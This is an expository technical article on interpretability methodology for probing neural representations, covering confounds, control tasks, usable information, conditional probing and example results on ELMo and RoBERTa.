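# Separating confounded factors when probing neural representations: conditional probing, residualizing and stratified datasets

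## What a probe score shows and how a correlated variable can produce it

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a vector of numbers called activations. This vector is the layer's representation of the input. Nobody decided what each number should stand for, and probing is a common way to find out what information the numbers hold. A researcher collects representations for many inputs, labels each input with some property, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the representation. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Training the probe does not change the network.

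In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In his formal account, a probe's score depends on the probe, the labelled data for the probe, the network, and the data used to train the network on its original task. The score therefore never reflects the network alone, and much of the difficulty in interpreting it comes from the labelled data.

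Suppose someone wants to know whether a language model represents a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service. They collect reviews, label each one as positive or negative about the service, and train a probe on the model's representations of the texts. Opinion of the service is the target (T). But people who liked the service mostly liked the food too. Opinion of the food is therefore a confound (N), a property distinct from the target that correlates with it in the data. A probe that detected only opinion of the food would still score quite well on opinion of the service.

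### How researchers score a probe

The researcher keeps some of the reviews out of training as a test set and computes the score only on those. A representation can contain thousands of numbers, so even a linear probe can fit a small training set by chance, and such a fit fails on new reviews. Decodability is how well the probe predicts the target on the test set.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is the simplest measure. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) uses the probe's raw sum without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example has a higher sum than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

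Cross-entropy applies to probes that output a probability. If the probe gives probability p to the correct label, the penalty for that example is log₂(1/p) bits. With two labels, the penalty is 1 bit for an even guess, 0.15 bits for a correct prediction at 90% confidence, and 3.32 bits for a wrong one at the same confidence. If the labels are equally common, a probe that has learned nothing averages a penalty of 1 bit per example, and the drop below 1 bit measures how much information about the label the probe extracted. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) reports its results in these units.

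### A probe that reads only the confound

Take 2,000 reviews, half of them positive about the service. In 90% of them the two opinions match, so the agreement rate is 0.9.

| | Positive about food (N = 1) | Negative about food (N = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive about service (T = 1) | 900 | 100 |
| Negative about service (T = 0) | 100 | 900 |

Suppose a probe decodes the food opinion perfectly, decodes nothing about the service, and outputs the food opinion as its prediction for service. Its accuracy on the 2,000 reviews is 90%, because it is right on all 1,800 reviews where the two opinions agree and wrong on all 200 where they differ (the conflict cases).

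Other measures don't expose the problem either. The probe's AUROC is also 0.90. If it assigns a well-calibrated 90% confidence to each prediction, its cross-entropy is 0.47 bits, so it appears to have extracted 0.53 bits about the service. A held-out test set doesn't help if it comes from the same source as the training reviews, because the agreement rate between food and service is the same in both. Holding out data protects against accidental patterns, but the link between food and service is a real pattern that generalizes to new reviews from that source.

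Most actual probes will depend partly on the confound and partly on the target, and overall accuracy is even less informative for them. A probe that is right on every review where the two agree but on only 60% of the conflict cases still scores 96% overall, because the 200 conflict cases can change the total by at most ten percentage points.

### A perfect score that still moves with the confound

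Counting errors on conflict cases catches a probe that relies entirely on the food opinion, but can miss one that relies on it partly. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), an experiment on how far probe scores shift when only a confound changes, opens with an example of this. The example compares two scores, T and T + aN, where T and N are each 0 or 1 and a is between 0 and 1.

With a = 0.6, the second score is 1.6 for a review that is positive about both service and food, 1 for one positive only about service, 0.6 for one positive only about food, and 0 for one positive about neither. Every review that is positive about service therefore scores higher than every review that is negative about it, so the AUROC is 1, the same as for the first score, which equals T. Any threshold between 0.6 and 1 gives 100% accuracy, including on the conflict cases. But if a reviewer rewrites only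 the sentence about the food to reverse its sentiment, the second score changes by 0.6 and the first stays the same.

This makes little difference when sorting reviews into two piles, but it matters a good deal when someone uses the score to measure service. For example, a restaurant's average "service" score would go up if it hired a better cook and kept the same waiters.

### Four questions

A probe result can bear on at least four questions, and papers have not always kept them apart:

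1. Is T decodable from the representation?
2. Is T decodable beyond what N already gives away?
3. Does the probe's score respond to T alone?
4. Does the network use T when it produces its output?

An ordinary held-out score shows only whether T is decodable. Methods for separating confounded factors address two further questions. The first is whether T is decodable from the representation beyond N. The food-reading probe leaves this open, because the representation might also contain the service opinion without the probe picking it up. Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, addresses this question by giving the probe the confound and measuring what the representation adds. The second question is whether a particular probe's score responds to T alone. The two answers can differ. With the score T + aN, T is fully decodable, including beyond N, but the score still changes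 with N.

Probe scores do not settle whether the network uses T. Belinkov attributes this to how researchers train the two models. They train the network on its task first, then train the probe on the network's frozen representations without reference to that task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) by training networks on data in which a linguistic property, such as verb tense, did not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these networks about as well as from networks that needed it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) raises the same objection to audits that use probe accuracy to measure how important a concept, such as a patient's sex or an imaging artifact, is to a network's decisions, because these audits produce false positives for concepts that merely correlate with the representation or the outcome.

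*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe for true and false statements on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and ranked the features in two ways: by how strongly the probe's weights align with them, and by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with about 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. When the researchers derived the rankings from one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. The size of the difference is therefore less certain than its direction, but both results show that a probe can rely heavily on features that have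 little effect on the model's answers.

### Where the confounding comes from

The simplest source is an association in the probe's training data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a case in which researchers probed a language model for the type of reasoning a problem calls for. The dataset for one type offered two answer choices and the datasets for the others offered four, so a probe could separate that type from the rest by the layout of the question. This confound is worse than the one in the restaurant table because the agreement rate between format and that reasoning type is 1. With no conflict cases, the two can't be told apart using those data.

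A probe can use the confound even when the target is easy to read, as Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates, the first for service and the second for food. Two reviews are positive about the service, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two are negative, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies all four correctly, and so does a probe that weights both coordinates equally. The reviews closest to the decision boundary are at distance 1 for the first probe and 1.41 for the second. A training method that maximizes the margin between the classes will therefore produce the second probe, although the food coordinate adds nothing to its accuracy.

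The proof covers probes trained to maximize the margin, and it requires that the confound line up with the target among the examples nearest the boundary, which here are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Kumar and his coauthors point out that logistic regression, the usual choice for a linear probe, approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training runs long enough and some mild conditions hold. So a standard training procedure can be expected to produce the mixture of T and N in the earlier example.

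Two variables can also be correlated because their meanings overlap, as with negation and sentiment. In the Amazon product reviews that Klein used, negation words such as "not" and "never" occur in 64% of the negative reviews and 30% of the positive ones. A researcher can balance those rates by choosing which reviews to include. But negation is one of the ways people express a negative opinion, and replacing "not good" with "bad" removes the negation and probably makes the opinion harsher. It is therefore unclear how a sentiment probe that ignored negation should score "not good".

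A representation may store two clearly distinct properties along overlapping directions, even when the data are perfectly balanced. In an idealized model, the representation is Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are vectors of length 1 and c is the cosine of the angle between them. The network adds u when the service was good and v when the food was good. With an agreement rate of 0.5, the food contributions cancel out, so the difference between the average representations of the two service classes points along u. A natural probe therefore scores each review by its projection on u, which equals T + cN plus noise. This is the earlier example with a = c. Klein measured cosines between 0.65 and 0.83 for service and food in restaurant reviews.

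A probe can avoid the overlap by reading along a direction perpendicular to v. With c = 0.7, however, such a direction of length 1 picks up only about 71% of the original service signal, which makes the probe less reliable if the noise is the same in every direction. Whether training finds the cleaner direction depends on the amount and kind of noise.

A probe on single words can also learn a lookup table from words to labels, because the representation of a word in a sentence usually retains a good deal of information about which word it is. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it sees the vector for "walk", whatever role the word plays in the sentence. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, imagine a classifier that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many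 words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the classifier may be detecting word identity and predicting the category from that.

### Control tasks and what they leave out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe acts as a lookup table from words to tags. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, keeping the tag frequencies close to those in the real data. If "walk" was assigned "adjective", every occurrence of "walk" was labelled an adjective. They then trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and remembering its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

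On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one small hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because this second probe could learn nearly any labelling of the vocabulary, its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that the probe relies on it there.

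*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same label in a control task. It also argues that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, so the task has little in common with a language task. Selectivity is still used, however. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar et al., 2026) used it to measure decodability while tracking twelve properties through the training of two language models.

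A control task measures how well a probe could exploit word identity if it had to, not how far it did so on the real task, and it does not address any other confound. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* therefore claims too much when it describes selectivity as isolating the contribution of the linguistic knowledge that a model encodes. Belinkov notes that it is also unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences. Suppose we try by giving each of the 2,000 restaurant reviews a random label. These labels are unrelated to the opinion of the food, so the probe that reads only that opinion gets about 50% of the held-out reviews right. It scored 90% on the real labels, so its selectivity is 40 points, even though it reads nothing about the service. Random labels are unrelated to both the target and the confound, so the subtraction cannot show which of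 them produced the 90%.

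## Theory: information a representation adds beyond a baseline

In conditional probing, the baseline (B) is the information the researcher gives the probe alongside the representation. It can be a single label, such as the reviewer's opinion of the food, or a vector, such as a network's embedding of a word before the network incorporates any context. Researchers used information theory to define what the representation adds to the baseline, but they disagreed about which definitions to use.

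### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If T takes each value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = Σ p(t) log₂(1/p(t)).

The entropy H(T) is the average cross-entropy penalty of a forecaster who knows only the probabilities of T's values. In the restaurant data, where T is the service opinion, it is 1 bit. If the forecaster also knows the food opinion N, the average penalty falls to the conditional entropy H(T | N), which is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits, the same as the cross-entropy of the food-reading probe.

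Mutual information is the drop from one to the other, I(T; N) = H(T) − H(T | N), which here is 0.531 bits. Conditional mutual information is the further drop for someone who already has a baseline:

I(T; R | B) = H(T | B) − H(T | B, R).

If B is the food opinion, this quantity is 0 bits when the representation R holds only the food opinion, and 0.469 bits when R holds both opinions exactly. So far, this seems to be what a researcher would want if they were worried that the probe was reading the food opinion.

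### Why mutual information cannot rank representations

The forecaster in these definitions is the best one possible, with no limit on computation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with RSA encryption. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, and anyone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it. The plain and encrypted texts therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the message's topic. In practice, a classifier can learn to predict the topic from the plain text but will learn almost nothing about it from the encrypted text.

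This follows from the data processing inequality. For any function f, I(T; f(X)) ≤ I(T; X), so processing X can lose information about T but can't add any. If f is reversible, the inequality also applies to its inverse, so the two quantities are equal.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* applied this to the language model BERT. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so the chance that two different sentences receive identical vectors is negligible, ignoring rounding. If this never happens, each sentence could in principle be recovered from its vectors, and BERT's representations would hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the raw text does. The same argument applies to every layer of every network that keeps sentences distinct. As an extreme case, Hewitt and colleagues note that a system that gave each sentence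 a unique serial number would hold as much of this information as BERT.

### The dispute over what probing should estimate

*Information-Theoretic Probing* nevertheless treats mutual information as the natural goal of probing. A probe's cross-entropy equals the true conditional entropy H(T | R) plus an error term, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the correct probabilities and the probe's. The error term is never negative, so H(T) minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. The paper therefore recommends the best-performing probe available, however complex. It also rejects the worry that motivated control tasks, that a powerful probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the representation, because there is no difference between the two under mutual information.

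The paper compares a representation R with a simpler baseline, which is some function of R, such as the identity of the word. It defines the gain as the information in R minus the information in the baseline. Because the baseline is a function of R, the gain equals the conditional mutual information and can't be negative.

The researchers trained large probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, from multilingual BERT and from fastText, a set of static word embeddings. In English, the fastText probe left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT probe 0.23, an estimated gain of 0.16 bits. The estimated gain was positive in five languages and zero or negative in the other six, down to −0.13 bits in Turkish. The paper attributes the zero and negative estimates to finite training data, which left the BERT probe further from its ideal than the fastText probe. *An information theoretic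 view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) likewise notes that the estimated gain is off by the difference between the two probes' KL terms, so it is accurate only when both probes fit about equally well.

The paper concludes that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the representation, because it would measure how much context helps to determine a word's part of speech, which is a fact about language. The paper allows that BERT might make grammatical information easier to extract, and it calls for future work to define ease of extraction rigorously.

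Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem and draw the opposite conclusion, that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. In a blog post about the work, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt imagines machines that take in a hard logic puzzle. One prints the solution in an unfamiliar code, with one nonsense word for "true" and another for "false". Another prints a unique number for each puzzle. Both outputs have the same mutual information with the solution, but someone with the first machine only has to work out which word means "true", while someone with the second is no better off. In Hewitt's view, a system knows "exactly what it makes easier to predict". He admits this has the odd consequence that the network comes to know more whenever someone invents a better way to extract information. To avoid this, he suggests treating any extraction result as a lower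 bound on what the network knows.

Whether a probe's limitations count as errors depends on what probing is meant to measure. Suppose a representation stores the service opinion in a form that no linear probe can read. If probing estimates mutual information, the linear probe's failure is an error that a better probe would correct. If probing measures ease of extraction, the failure correctly shows that the opinion isn't linearly available. The second view fits better with why people compare layers and networks, since under the first view all of them would score the same, whatever the data.

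Pimentel, who was first author on *Information-Theoretic Probing*, later moved some way in this direction. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the earlier conclusion unintuitive and propose a measure that depends on the amount of training data. It measures how much access to the representation reduces a learner's average penalty after the learner has seen a given number of examples. The measure can be negative because, with very little data, BERT's long vectors caused the learner to overfit and predict worse than a simple categorical distribution would have.

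### Usable information

Hewitt and colleagues chose a measure from Xu and colleagues that limits the predictor instead. The researcher first states a predictive family V, the set of predictors allowed, such as all linear probes. Each predictor takes an input and outputs a probability for every label. The V-entropy H_V(T | R) is the lowest average penalty that predictors in V can reach when predicting T from R. (If no single predictor reaches the minimum, it is the limit that they approach.) H_V(T) is the same quantity when the predictor receives no information about the input. The V-information, or usable information, is the difference:

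I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear predictors that output a normal distribution of fixed width, V-information is proportional to the variance of the target multiplied by the R² of linear regression, a statistic most researchers already use. The notation has an arrow because one variable can be far easier to predict from the other than the reverse. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than decrypting it without the key.

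The data processing inequality does not hold for V-information, because decrypting a message increases the information a simple classifier can extract from it. Xu and colleagues describe this as creating usable information through computation. *Data Checklist* (2024), which later applied V-information to testing datasets, more carefully describes processing as making existing information more usable without adding any. V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the estimation error that typically shrink with the inverse square root of the sample size and are tighter for simpler families of predictors.

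Pimentel and Cotterell show that, under some conditions, their measure converges to V-information as the amount of data grows without limit. V-information does not depend on how many examples a probe needs, so two representations can have equal V-information even if a probe needs a hundred examples to learn from one and a million to learn from the other.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to several inputs, which gives the conditional form:

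I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R).

Conditional probing estimates the information a representation R adds beyond a baseline B by training two probes of the same kind. One receives B concatenated with a vector of zeros, and the other receives B concatenated with R. The estimate is the first probe's held-out cross-entropy minus the second's.

The definition places one requirement on V, that it must allow predictors to ignore an input. Xu and colleagues call this optional ignorance. With several inputs, it means that if some inputs to any predictor in V are held at fixed values, V must also contain a predictor that gives the resulting outputs whatever those inputs actually are. Linear probes meet the requirement because a weight of zero removes an input. A neural network with a random, frozen first layer can fail to meet it, because that layer mixes the inputs and later layers may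 be unable to separate them.

Optional ignorance guarantees that conditional V-information, H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R), is never negative. For the best predictor of T from B, which receives zeros in place of R, V also contains a predictor that receives both B and R and makes the same predictions whatever the value of R. The best predictor with access to both must do at least as well, so H_V(T | B, R) is no larger than H_V(T | B).

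The guarantee holds for the best predictors in V, which training may not find. When the training set is small and R has many dimensions, the second probe can overfit and do worse on held-out data than the first. A clearly negative estimate is a sign of overfitting and suggests that a small positive estimate from the same setup may also be too low.

### Subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it

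Before conditional probing, researchers usually used baselined probing, in which they trained one probe on the representation and another on the baseline and subtracted the scores. Hewitt illustrates the difference with a four-word sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. The baseline is an embedding that depends only on the word, so the probe has to give both occurrences the more common tag and gets three of the four words right (75%).

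Hewitt then imagines a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word, and is otherwise a vector of zeros. A probe on this representation gets only the unusual "record" right, so its accuracy is 25% and the baselined score is 25 − 75 = −50 points. A probe with access to both inputs can take the usual tags from the baseline and the exception from the representation. It gets all four words right, so the conditional score is 100 − 75 = +25 points. The baselined score looks like a clear failure, even though the representation holds everything of interest in this sentence, given that context matters only for the exceptions.

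In general, the conditional score minus the baselined score is I_V(B → T | R), the information in the baseline that the representation lacks. In Hewitt's example, this difference is 75 points of accuracy. Baselined probing subtracts it from the representation's score, which is reasonable when choosing which of two inputs to use but a mistake when testing whether the representation contains anything beyond the confound.

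The formula also explains why *Information-Theoretic Probing* could treat the two methods as one. If every vector is unique and the probe is unlimited, the probe can always identify the word from R, so the baseline has nothing that R lacks. Hewitt's imaginary representation breaks the first condition by giving all ordinary words the same vector. Actual probes break the second, since a linear probe may no longer be able to identify the word from a layer that in principle keeps enough information to do so. The baselined score then falls with depth even if the layer still encodes everything that context contributes. Hewitt and colleagues found roughly this for part of speech in the language models ELMo and RoBERTa.

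### A close confound leaves little to add

Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, so a representation can add at most H_V(T | B), the uncertainty about T that remains given the baseline. When the baseline is the food opinion, the agreement rate determines this maximum.

| Agreement rate | Conflict cases in 2,000 reviews | Most that a representation can add (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 |
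| 0.9 | 200 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 0.081 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A representation that encoded the service opinion perfectly would score 0.469 bits on one dataset and 0.081 bits on another, even with the same network. At an agreement rate of 1, it would score 0 bits, as would a representation that didn't encode the service opinion at all. A low conditional score is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't encode the target, unless the maximum possible score is high.

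Dividing the score by the ceiling makes datasets easier to compare. A score of 0.05 bits is 62% of the ceiling at an agreement rate of 0.99 and 11% at 0.9. But at 0.99 the estimate depends on 20 reviews, and a test set with a fifth of the data would contain only about four of them.

Some reviews also leave the opinion of the service unclear, so that even the full text can't predict it. This makes the achievable maximum lower than the table implies. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) addresses this by pairing the baseline, which the researcher chooses to suit the scientific question, with a ceiling on how well the full input can predict the target.

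### A weak probe can overlook what the baseline contains

For example, a dataset might contain the phrases "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" equally often. Sentiment is positive for "good" and "not bad", and negative for "bad" and "not good". The baseline is two bits, one for whether "not" is present and one for the adjective. The target is the sentiment, which the representation stores as a single number.

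Neither baseline bit predicts sentiment on its own, and no weighted sum of the two separates the positive phrases from the negative ones. This is the XOR (exclusive or) problem. With only the baseline, a linear probe can do no better than a 50/50 guess, which gives a loss of 1 bit. Adding the representation reduces the loss to 0, so the conditional V-information is 1 bit. The conditional mutual information, however, is 0, because the two baseline bits together determine the sentiment.

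Whether 1 bit is the right answer depends on the question. Hewitt considers combining the negation with the adjective to be useful work that probing should detect. But the score is misleading for someone who wants to rule out that the representation reflects only those two features of the phrase, because in this example the representation reflects nothing else. They can fix this by giving the baseline a separate indicator for each of the four combinations. A linear probe then predicts sentiment perfectly from the baseline, and the conditional score drops to 0. A single yes/no confound doesn't need this fix, since a linear probe can already fit any relationship between one bit and the target. Listing every combination is impossible for a baseline such as a word embedding, which has hundreds of continuous numbers.

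A more powerful probe can also raise the score. Suppose T and B are independent coin flips, and R is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. B and R together determine T, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe can't combine them to predict T and scores 0. Replacing linear probes with unlimited ones therefore lowers the score from 1 to 0 in the sentiment example and raises it from 0 to 1 in this one, so a linear probe's conditional score is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the conditional mutual information. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately don't say which probe family V is correct. They advise choosing V for reasons outside the theory and treating the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

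### A noisy baseline leaves part of the confound behind

Researchers often lack exact labels for the confound. Suppose the food labels B come from a classifier that makes random errors on 10% of reviews, and the service opinion still agrees with the true food opinion in 90% of reviews. B then matches the service opinion in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of reviews, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the service opinion.

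Adding a representation that holds the true food opinion and nothing about the service lowers the uncertainty to 0.469 bits. The representation appears to add 0.21 bits about the service beyond the food, although it only corrects the food labels. This is almost half of what a perfect representation of the service opinion could add to a perfect food label, so it could easily be mistaken for a real finding. If the food labels were wrong on 1% of reviews, the spurious addition would be about 0.025 bits.

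Social scientists have the same problem when they control for a variable that they measure badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature correctly reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions, the link between sales and deaths was still statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for these ratings.

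More data makes the error more likely, because the leftover correlation is a real feature of the measured variables and is easier to detect in a larger sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated false positive rates for tests with a nominal rate of 5%, at different levels of measurement reliability, which is the share of a measurement's variance that comes from the thing measured. At a reliability of 0.4, the false positive rate was 48% with 3,000 observations and 76% with 30,000, even though the correlations in the larger case were weaker. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally accept, the rate with 30,000 observations was still 25%. Probing datasets can easily be this large, so a tiny p-value for a conditional score doesn't rule out a false positive caused by a noisy baseline.

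An unreliable baseline can be a bigger problem in probing than in the analyses Westfall and Yarkoni studied. They found that false positives peak at moderate reliability, because when every measurement is very poor, no association is strong enough to detect. In a probing study, only the baseline may be poor. The network receives the whole review and may represent the food opinion much more accurately than the label does. As the label's error rate rises towards 50%, the spurious added information therefore keeps growing, up to 0.531 bits, which is all the information the food opinion gives about the service.

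Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which include measurement error explicitly. A simpler check for probing is to label a sample of the confound by hand, estimate the baseline's error rate, and repeat the calculation above. If a representation that encodes only the confound could produce a score as large as the observed one, the observed score doesn't show that the probed representation encodes the target.

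### Conditioning can create a dependence

The baselines in the examples so far were too weak, but a baseline can also contain too much. Let R and T be independent coin flips, and let B be 1 when they differ. R alone contains no information about T, but B and R together determine T, so the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. Hewitt and colleagues prove that the conditional score is 0 if R is independent of T and B jointly. The example doesn't meet this condition because R is independent of T and of B separately, but not of the pair.

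A linear probe can't exploit this pattern, but it can exploit a more natural one. Suppose a researcher balances the restaurant data so that service and food opinions are independent, then uses the reviewer's overall rating as the baseline. The rating is the number of things the reviewer liked: 0, 1 or 2. A rating of 0 or 2 determines the service opinion, but a rating of 1 makes both opinions equally likely. Half of the reviews have a rating of 1, so the baseline leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. If the representation holds only the food opinion, a linear probe can subtract that from the rating to get the service opinion exactly. The representation then appears to add 0.5 bits about the service, although on its own it contains no information about the service.

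Statisticians call a variable like the overall rating a collider, because two causes meet in it. Here it would be better not to condition at all, since an ordinary probe on the representation would correctly find nothing. Researchers can't tell from the scores alone whether a baseline is a collider. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* makes a related point about medical statistics. The correlations can be identical whether sodium intake is a common cause of energy intake and blood pressure or a step between them, and researchers run the same test in both cases. Choosing a baseline therefore requires knowing how it came about. Word identity is usually safe, because the writer's choice of word isn't a summary of its part of speech and the network's representation. An overall rating, or a label that annotators assigned after considering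 several aspects of a text, may not be.

### Why no test of conditional independence works without assumptions

Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, when B is continuous, no useful statistical test can determine from R, T and B alone, without a choice of V, whether R contains anything about T beyond B. If a test gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time in every case where R and T are independent given B, it also detects a dependence at most 5% of the time in every case where one exists, whatever the sample size. This is no better than ignoring the data and reporting a dependence at random 5% of the time. By contrast, a researcher can test whether R and T are related at all, without assumptions about the distribution, by shuffling the labels many times and comparing the results with the real data.

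The proof starts with a test that detects, more than 5% of the time, that R and T are dependent given B. It cuts B off after a great many binary digits and appends the digits of R. The new baseline is almost identical to the old one, so the test still reports a dependence more than 5% of the time. But R can now be read from the baseline and adds nothing to it, so every such report is a false alarm. A test that keeps false alarms to 5% in all such cases therefore can't detect any dependence more than 5% of the time. The full proof also adds a little noise to keep the variables continuous, and it holds even if R and T are discrete.

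As with the encrypted message, a word embedding could in principle hide any information in its last decimal places, and no finite dataset can rule that out. The theorem doesn't apply to conditional probing, which measures only the information that probes in V can use. A linear probe can't read the distant digits of a number, so information hidden there doesn't count as part of the baseline. But as in the sentiment example, a positive score may mean only that V is too weak to use what the baseline already contains.

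Shah and Peters propose a test that relies on different assumptions. When R and T are single numbers, the test predicts each of them from B by regression, multiplies the two prediction errors for each example, and checks whether the products average to zero. It is valid if the regressions are accurate enough. Under mild further conditions, it is enough for each regression's mean squared error to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. The test can detect only dependences that leave the prediction errors correlated. Removing a confound by regression before training a probe similarly depends on how well the regression captures the confound's effect.

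The impossibility result also does not apply if the baseline takes only a few values. Shah and Peters note that if it takes two values, one can test for ordinary independence within each and combine the results. In the restaurant data, this means testing whether the representation predicts the service opinion among the 1,000 reviews that are positive about the food, and separately among the 1,000 that are negative about it.

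## Conditional probing on natural data

Natural data are texts or other records that a researcher labels but does not design, so the researcher does not control how strongly the target and the confound correlate. Conditional probing leaves these data unchanged and uses the confound as the baseline.

### The procedure step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a representation holds the service opinion beyond the food opinion in the restaurant reviews. The steps are:

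1. Choose the baseline B and write it as a vector. Here it is a single number, 1 if the review is positive about the food and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose the predictive family V, usually linear probes that output probabilities, and the layer that supplies the representation R.
3. Divide the reviews into training, validation and test sets, keeping related reviews (such as several by one person) in the same set.
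4. Train a baseline probe on [B; 0], which is B followed by one zero for each number in R. The zeros are only a placeholder. Hewitt and colleagues note that any other constant would do, as would training on B alone.
5. Train a joint probe on [B; R], which is B followed by R.
6. Tune each probe separately on the validation set, including how strongly training penalizes large weights.
7. Compute both probes' average cross-entropy on the test set and subtract the joint probe's from the baseline probe's. Most software reports cross-entropy in nats, which use natural logarithms, so divide by 0.693 to get bits.
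8. Estimate an interval by bootstrapping. Draw reviews at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, and recompute the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

Both probes should be evaluated on the same bootstrap samples. They tend to make errors on the same ambiguous reviews, so much of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between their scores. If the reviews come in related groups, the researcher should resample whole groups. The resulting interval reflects chance variation in the choice of test reviews but not in training, so it is worth retraining both probes a few times with different random seeds or training samples.

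### Part of speech in ELMo and RoBERTa

Hewitt and colleagues first used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity explains why ELMo's first layer predicts parts of speech slightly better than its second. The baseline was ELMo's context-independent embedding of each word.

The baselined scores were 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, and the conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so word identity seems to explain about half of the first layer's advantage. That share is rough because the published scores have only two decimal places.

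The study covered five properties. Four were labels for single words in OntoNotes, an annotated corpus of English text: a coarse part of speech with 17 tags, a finer English-specific part of speech, the word's grammatical relation to the word that governs it, and whether it belongs to a named entity such as a person or place. The fifth was the sentiment of sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset, for which the researchers averaged the vectors of all the words in each sentence. Each probe used an affine function (a weighted sum plus a constant for each label), then a softmax to turn the sums into probabilities.

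RoBERTa has twelve contextual layers, which gives word identity more room to fade. Subtracting the losses that the study lists for each probe gives these scores in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 4 | Baselined, layer 12 | Conditional, layer 4 | Conditional, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
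| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| Named entity | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |
| Sentiment | 0.098 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.076 |

For coarse part of speech, the baselined score falls by 0.044 bits between RoBERTa's layers 4 and 12, but the conditional score falls by only 0.007 bits. In the later layers, a linear probe mostly loses information it could get from the word alone, such as that "table" is usually a noun. Information that depends on context remains almost as easy to extract. From the baselined score alone, RoBERTa would seem to gradually discard grammatical information.

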